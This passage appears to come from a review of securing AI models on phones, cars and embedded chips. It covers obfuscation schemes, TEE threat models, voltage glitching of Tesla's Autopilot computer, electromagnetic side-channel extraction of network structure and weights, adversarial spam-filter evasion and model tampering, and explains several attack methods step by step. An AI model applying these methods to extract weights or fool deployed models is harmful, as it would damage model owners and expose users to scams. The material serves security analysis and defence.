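Amulet still has to calculate the effect of T, but does so while the device is idle. For the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, this and other preparation took about 0.72 seconds for each inference after the first. If every generated token counts as one inference, a 200-token answer would need more than two minutes of preparation. On a laptop with an Intel TEE, the inference itself took 2.8–4.8 times as long as without protection. Some scrambled image models were about three times their original size.

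Mao and colleagues claim to prove that the scrambled model reveals no information about the weights, but that looks too strong. Doubling every weight in W doubles every number in Q₁⁻¹WQ₂, so someone who knows how Amulet draws its random matrices could learn something about the size of the weights. For GELU, a common step between layers, the equations also give the GPU the true values in shuffled order, mixed with altered copies. Neither leak reveals the weights themselves.

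*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents ConvShatter, a method for protecting convolutional networks, which mostly process images. ConvShatter splits each filter into a private part and a mixture of shared parts, adds decoys and shuffles everything. The TEE stores the information needed to put the results back together.

The paper describes its noise in two incompatible ways. The preparation procedure creates one noise mask and stores its effect, while the inference procedure draws new noise for each input but subtracts the stored effect. If the system uses one mask, an attacker could expose it with an all-zero input and remove it from every later input, but would still have to undo the decoys and the shuffling. If it draws new noise each time, subtracting the stored effect would give wrong answers. The TEE could fix this by calculating a new effect for each input, but precomputation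 was meant to avoid that work. Saini and colleagues tested neither ConvShatter nor Amulet.

Zheng and colleagues report that ConvShatter kept about 71% of the speed of their baseline, and that attackers who used the scrambled weights did only 0.56 times as well as attackers who just queried the model. The second figure reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. Attackers who do better without the weights would ignore them, so the protection can't push the ratio below 1. The abstract also still contains a note to replace a performance figure with the real one, which is a reason to treat the results with caution.

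### When the attacker holds the phone

| What the phone's owner might do | TZ-LLM | Vandenberghe and colleagues | Amulet | MirageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the operating system | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Read the TEE's memory by physical means | Out of scope | Out of scope | Assumed impossible | Assumed impossible |
| Use side channels | Out of scope | Out of scope | Left to other defences | Left to future work |
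| Train a copy on the model's answers | Not addressed | Not addressed | Out of scope | Accepted as a remaining attack |

The exclusion in the second row matters most for TZ-LLM, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt its memory. The interposer attacks on servers had to overcome encryption, whereas on a phone the decrypted weights are in the memory chips while the model runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could recover them with a cold-boot attack, and leave the problem to future hardware that encrypts memory. Phone makers often mount the memory on top of the processor, which makes it harder to reach but leaves its contents unencrypted.

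Whether this exclusion is reasonable depends on what the model owner would lose from one successful theft. The phones usually all carry the same weights, so only one extraction has to succeed. If each of ten million owners independently has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting and publishing the weights, the chance that at least one does so is 99.995%.

If a model's value depends on no competitor ever getting a copy, its threat model can't leave out physical attacks. A rival company can buy a phone and hire a laboratory to extract the model with the kinds of physical methods covered in the next section. The same applies to a model whose theft would be dangerous.

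The exclusion is more reasonable for a vendor that mainly wants to stop mass copying by software. Without TrustZone, one person could write a tool that extracts the model on any rooted phone, and thousands of app developers could use it to avoid paying for a licence. With TZ-LLM, the tool would have to exploit a flaw in the secure world or the hardware. A laboratory could still extract and publish the weights, but a company that built a product on them would risk a lawsuit, and the vendor might replace the model within a year.

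A threat model that leaves out physical attacks is also reasonable for a model tuned on one person's messages or voice. Those weights differ from phone to phone, and the user wants to keep them secret too. The likely attacker is then malicious software that arrives over the internet and has no physical access to the memory chips, though a stolen phone would still be a risk.

Side channels in TZ-LLM seem to be a smaller concern. The normal world can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. Wang and colleagues expect this information to reveal the model's structure but not its weights. They know of no public case in which side channels exposed the weights of a language model on a phone.

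None of these designs prevents the last attack in the table, in which a phone's owner asks the model as many questions as the phone can process and trains another model on the answers. An API provider can limit queries or close an account, but no provider monitors a model that works offline. Amulet slows copying by returning only the final label from an image classifier, without the confidence scores, but an assistant that writes text has to reveal much more.

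### What can still happen to the user

Protecting a model on a phone doesn't protect the user's prompt. With TZ-LLM, the prompt still comes from an ordinary app, so malware that controls the operating system can read both the prompt and the answer. Mao and colleagues explicitly leave the user's input out of Amulet's goals because the user owns both the data and the device. This reasoning assumes the user also controls what runs on the device, which isn't true of an infected phone. The app's developer can also upload prompts, even if the model runs locally.

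Research on these systems concentrates on the model owner. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. Half of the defences dealt with intellectual property theft, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial inputs, the kind used in evasion attacks, but none of the defence papers did.

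Such inputs can reach a user by text message. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters into 20 messages and changed the label that Apple's Indian-English spam filter gave to 13 of them. They got a similar result for the US version, but had to substitute a component they could not recover. Without any manipulation, the filters labelled eight or nine out of ten phishing messages as "transactional", the category for messages such as receipts. The samples are small, and the researchers did not test whether the messages would have reached an inbox.

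Readable weights make this kind of attack easier, because a scammer can try thousands of variations on their own computer before sending one. Sun and colleagues raised the same concern in 2020 about stolen face-recognition models, which could help an impostor find an image that unlocks someone else's account. Keeping weights secret therefore also gives users some protection, although a scammer with the same kind of phone can still test messages on it.

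An attacker with deeper access can change the model. On a virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues edited 16 bytes of a model that predicts whom the user will contact, which changed its answer for seven of eight test inputs. They saw no check that would have detected the edit at runtime. An ordinary iPhone keeps these files on a sealed, read-only volume, so the attack required a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on the operating system. A user who jailbreaks a phone to copy its models also removes the sealed volume's protection from the models they rely on.

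## Extracting models from cars and embedded chips

The designs for phones treat physical attacks on the chip as out of scope. A company that puts a model in a car, camera or drone can't reasonably do the same, because anyone can buy a second-hand unit or steal one and work on it for months. The attacker therefore starts at access level 4. The weights, the device's keys and the data it has recorded are at risk, and one opened device can also endanger others of the same type.

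*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, describes a typical threat model for a captured device. The threat model assumes that the model owner and its software release process are trustworthy, and treats supply chain compromise and theft of the owner's signing keys as separate scenarios.

### How a drop in voltage defeats a startup check

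A processor works in time with a clock. During each tick, signals pass through a chain of transistors, and a register then stores the result. The result is reliable only if

d(V) + s ≤ T,

where T is the length of a tick, d(V) is the time the signals take at supply voltage V, and s is the short time for which the register needs a stable input. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief drop can make d(V) too long and leave a wrong value in the register. Engineers call this voltage glitching. It is a form of fault injection, which means causing hardware errors on purpose.

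Most such errors do nothing or crash the chip. But when a device starts, code built into the chip checks whether the maker signed the software it is about to load. An error during that check can make the chip accept an attacker's software.

In December 2023, three doctoral students at TU Berlin presented an attack of this type on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance computer. They used a circuit board from a scrapped car, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*. They needed specialist knowledge of how the computer starts, and tools that Notebookcheck says cost €600. The attack gave them full control of the operating system, so they could extract program code, user data and the unique key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers (Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*). They did not list the driving model's weights among the results. The team reported its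 findings to Tesla, which had not responded publicly when *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* appeared.

The team later attacked the next version of the computer, Hardware 4. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on one chip, a success rate of 0.5%. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success came about every six seconds, and the chance of at least one within a minute exceeds 99.99%. An attacker who owns the device can keep restarting it until an attempt succeeds, so the low success rate offers little protection.

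This time, the researchers got much closer to the weights. Tesla sends the weights to the car encrypted, and the computer decrypts them only inside the protected memory of its AI accelerator. The researchers did not report breaking into that memory, but the decryption key passes through another processor's memory, and they list it among the secrets an attacker can extract. Someone with the key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the model on another machine, though the researchers don't report doing so.

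Two of the chip's master keys seemed safe. The hardware loads them straight into its encryption engine, so software can use them but never read them. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend handling keys this way whenever possible.

They also found no new defences against glitching in Hardware 4. Tesla introduced Hardware 4 in 2023, before that December's talk on the earlier attack, so the finding doesn't show that Tesla ignored the attack.

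### Reading a network's structure from its emissions

Electric current creates a magnetic field, and the current in a chip changes with what the chip computes. A probe held just above the chip can record the resulting changes in the field. Different layers of a neural network leave different patterns in the recording, and a larger layer usually leaves a longer pattern.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to recover the structure of networks on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator. Their equipment included a sensitive probe on a motorised table, an oscilloscope and a device that recognises signal patterns in real time. They removed the fan and heat sink to get closer to the chip. Their attacker knows which software framework the device uses, can feed it random inputs and can run other networks on it. The attacker doesn't need to know the target network's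 design or training data, or see its outputs.

The attack tries every plausible configuration of the first layer, compares each recording with the target's, keeps the best match and moves on to the next layer. Each layer has about 5,500 possible configurations, so two layers take about 11,000 recordings this way, compared with some 30 million to try every combination. Guessing a cached prompt one token at a time reduces the number of attempts in the same way. At roughly three hours per layer, a network with 28 layers takes three and a half days, and one with 242 layers takes a month.

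Across 18 networks, the attack identified 99.91% of the structure correctly, and its mistakes were small. In one layer, it found 963 nodes instead of 965. But 17 of the networks contain junctions where the outputs of several layers meet, and the researchers assumed the attacker would correctly guess which layers feed each junction. They had a method for finding these connections, but it requires setting chosen weights in the target to zero and works for only one of the two types of junction.

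The attack recovered no weights, so AlphaGalileo's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, overstates the result in saying that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". Without the weights, the thief has an untrained network, and some of the designs tested, such as MobileNet and ResNet-50, are already public. A secret design would be more valuable to a thief, and attacks on weights usually require knowing the design first.

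The researchers disclosed the vulnerability to Google, but they don't mention a fix. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding protection to existing Edge TPUs. Emissions from the same chip can also expose its user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues present an attack that recovers the input instead of the model, and they point out that such devices often process medical images or biometric data.

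### From structure to weights

A chip can't compute a large weighted sum in one go. It adds one product, or a few, at a time:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j,

where x_j is an input, w_j the secret weight and s_j the running total. When the register changes from the old total to the new one, some of its bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy. An attacker who knows the inputs and the old total can guess the weight, predict how many bits would flip for each input, and check which guess best matches the recordings.

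Suppose that the register starts at zero and the weight is either 3 or 5:

| Input | New total if the weight is 3 | Bits flipped | New total if the weight is 5 | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 (01001) | 2 | 15 (01111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (01111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 |
| 6 | 18 (10010) | 2 | 30 (11110) | 4 |

If the signal is stronger for inputs 3 and 6 than for input 5, the weight is 5. On a real GPU, many other calculations run at the same time, so the attacker has to average out their noise over a huge number of recordings.

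In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU in this way. Their targets were NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which companies build into robots and cameras. They knew the network's structure and used an identical board to learn where and when each weight leaks. They report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on the Jetson Nano. Recording took ten days and up to 20 million measurements, and each weight then took about six minutes of computation.

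At that rate, a network with five million weights would take one GPU 57 years. But the work is easy to split, so 1,000 GPUs could finish in about three weeks. The researchers considered a full extraction beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. A language model with 7 billion weights would take 1,000 GPUs about 80 years. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which doesn't help a model's owner when the user is the attacker.

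Later work made the measurements more efficient. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They attacked the Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the computation in large models. By combining several signals that depend on the same weight, they identified one weight after about 10,000 recordings.

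The researchers also detected traces of a language model's weights one metre from a desktop GPU, through glass. This required two million recordings, and they assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in each calculation. They say the long-range attack isn't yet practical.

Their more worrying point is that fine-tuned models can have far fewer secret numbers to extract. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that adds a product of two thin matrices to each large matrix. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, that can mean 32,768 secret numbers instead of 4.2 million.

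The best reason for doubt comes from *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the paper on the first Jetson attack. In that earlier paper, the researchers expected deeper layers to need no more recordings than shallow ones. The 2026 simulations gave the attacker noise-free measurements, yet the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with depth, even for an approximate copy. A network with eight layers took 5,000 recordings and one with 11 took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for one with 21. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

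They give two main reasons. Deeper layers discard detail, so their inputs vary less and give the attacker fewer distinct cases to compare. Rounding also hides small weights. In a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 8 are 0.0078 apart. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 therefore gives 8, so no measurement of the total can distinguish the two additions.

A thief may not need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that a copy that works about as well as the original takes far fewer recordings than an exact one. Still, they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. *Guess My Weight* (2026), another study, recovers a single full-precision weight from power measurements. For now, stealing the decryption key, as the Tesla researchers could, seems more practical because one key unlocks all the weights.

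### Which defences survive a captured device

Oesch and colleagues divide attackers into four classes, A1 to A4. These don't exactly match the four access levels, because the review divides physical attackers by their equipment and has no separate class for co-tenants.

| Class in the review | What the attacker can do | Access level |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Choose inputs and observe outputs | 1 |
| A2 | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the protected area | 2 or 3 |
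| A3 | Hold the device, read its storage, measure emissions and cause limited faults | 4 |
| A4 | Also open the chip package and probe the circuits inside | 4, with a laboratory |

The attacks on Tesla's computer, the Edge TPU and the Jetson boards all fall into A3. The review assesses eight types of defence:

| Defence | Classes it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on software at startup and during updates | A2 and A3 | Approved software may itself be malicious |
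| TEE | A2 and some of A3 | Physical resistance varies by chip |
| Encrypted configuration of an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | A2 and A3 | Weights stored elsewhere, and leaks while the chip runs |
| Masking and hiding of signals | Some of A3 | High cost, and attackers who adapt |
| Models locked to one device | A1 to A3, depending on the design | Copying the model's behaviour through queries |
| Attestation and monitoring | A2 and A3 | Inputs that nobody has tested |
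| A different model on each device | Limits damage after extraction | Shared keys and software flaws |
| Watermarks | Help to trace a leak | Private use of a stolen model |

No defence in the table covers A4, which, according to the review, requires a separate physical barrier. The first row also looks optimistic, because the TU Berlin team defeated startup checks with A3 equipment. These checks protect a captured device only if the chip also resists glitching.

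Masking directly addresses emissions by splitting a secret value w into a random number r and the remainder w − r. The chip works on the two parts separately, so neither part alone reveals w. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which masking multiplied a combined measure of chip area and delay by about five. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that found masking too demanding for microcontrollers, which leaves these chips with less demanding measures such as startup checks and blocks on reading out the memory.

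Lower-overhead ways to disguise the signal have not worked well. Shuffling the order of the calculations makes recordings harder to combine, but researchers have recovered the order from the emissions. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks another low-overhead defence, based on approximate calculation.

The review also examines a way to change the weights without changing the answers. The device would reorder and rescale each layer's neurons, and the next layer would undo the change, much as each layer in Amulet undoes the previous layer's disguise. If a device did this at every restart, an attacker couldn't combine recordings from different sessions. But the Jetson attacker could leave the board running for ten days and combine recordings from that one session. Changing the weights for every answer would prevent this but take more computation and memory.

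### How one opened device endangers a fleet

Robots made by the Chinese company Unitree show the danger of a shared key. They accept encrypted Bluetooth messages during Wi-Fi setup, but the encryption keys were built into the firmware, and a researcher published them in July 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attack called UniPwn used these keys and other flaws to take over a robot, which could then infect others within Bluetooth range without any action by their users. In February 2026, *CVE-2026-1442*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), described a similar weakness in the encryption of firmware updates. The weakness appeared to affect every product Unitree then sold, although nobody had publicly documented a way to subvert the update process itself.

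Each Tesla computer, by contrast, has its own board key, so an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that computer. Suppose an attacker wants to take over a fleet of 10,000 delivery robots, where developing the attack costs €20,000 and opening each robot costs €500.

| Attacker's aim | Cost if all robots share one key | Cost if each robot has its own key |
|---|---|---|
| Take over one robot | €20,500 | €20,500 |
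| Take over all 10,000 | €20,500 | €5,020,000 |
| Copy the model they all run | €20,500 | €20,500 |

Separate keys raise the attacker's cost from about €2 per robot with a shared key to €502, and the attacker also has to get hold of every robot. If separate keys cost the operator €2 each to install and manage, spending €20,000 on them adds about €5 million to the cost of taking over the fleet.

Giving each robot its own key makes no difference in the last row, because every key decrypts the same weights. As with the spam filters on phones, an attacker who steals a copy can also use it to prepare inputs that fool all the other robots.

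In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving each device its own variant of the model. Their system, VeilNN, adds redundant neurons, alters weights and rearranges layers while trying to preserve the model's accuracy. It reduced the success of attacks carried over from one device to another by 49% on average and 81% at best. Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit of this variation to shrink as the attacker captures more devices. An attacker who captures even one variant still has a working model, so this defence protects other users better than it protects the owner's investment.

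As on a hospital's server, revoking a key can't recall weights that someone has already extracted. Shutting down suspicious devices can also be dangerous. Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a heart monitor after a false alarm could do as much harm as an attack, and an attacker who can trigger the alarm could cause the interruption deliberately.

### The owner and the thief

Glitching works the same way for a thief, a rival company and the car's lawful owner. In a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla said it could not find certain data about the collision. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. According to the Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), within minutes he found the data, which had been marked for deletion,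 and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

The same person helped the TU Berlin team obtain hardware. Kühnapfel and colleagues see their attack as a threat to Tesla's intellectual property, but also as a way for outsiders to investigate accidents, privacy violations and security flaws. They warn that this opportunity is closing. Early Autopilot computers stored their data unencrypted, while later ones encrypt it.

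Owners can also misuse this access. An earlier attack by the team on Tesla's entertainment system temporarily let owners switch on features they hadn't paid for.

| Protection | Whom it serves | Whom it can obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Startup checks | The maker, and owners at risk from malware | Owners who want to repair or modify the device |
| Encrypted storage | The maker, and owners whose device is stolen | Owners and crash investigators |
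| Encrypted weights | The maker, and users whom an attacker with the weights could harm | Researchers who test the model's safety |
| A separate key for each device | The maker and all the other owners | Almost nobody |
| Masking and shielding | The maker, and users whose inputs would leak | Buyers, who pay for extra hardware or lose speed |

A car's owner has a strong claim to its crash recordings but a much weaker one to a copy of the maker's model. If the recordings and the model were encrypted under different keys, the maker could give the owner the recordings without exposing the model's weights. Lawful inspection would then depend less on breaking into the car's computer. But a maker facing a lawsuit over a crash has little reason to hand over the key to the recordings voluntarily.
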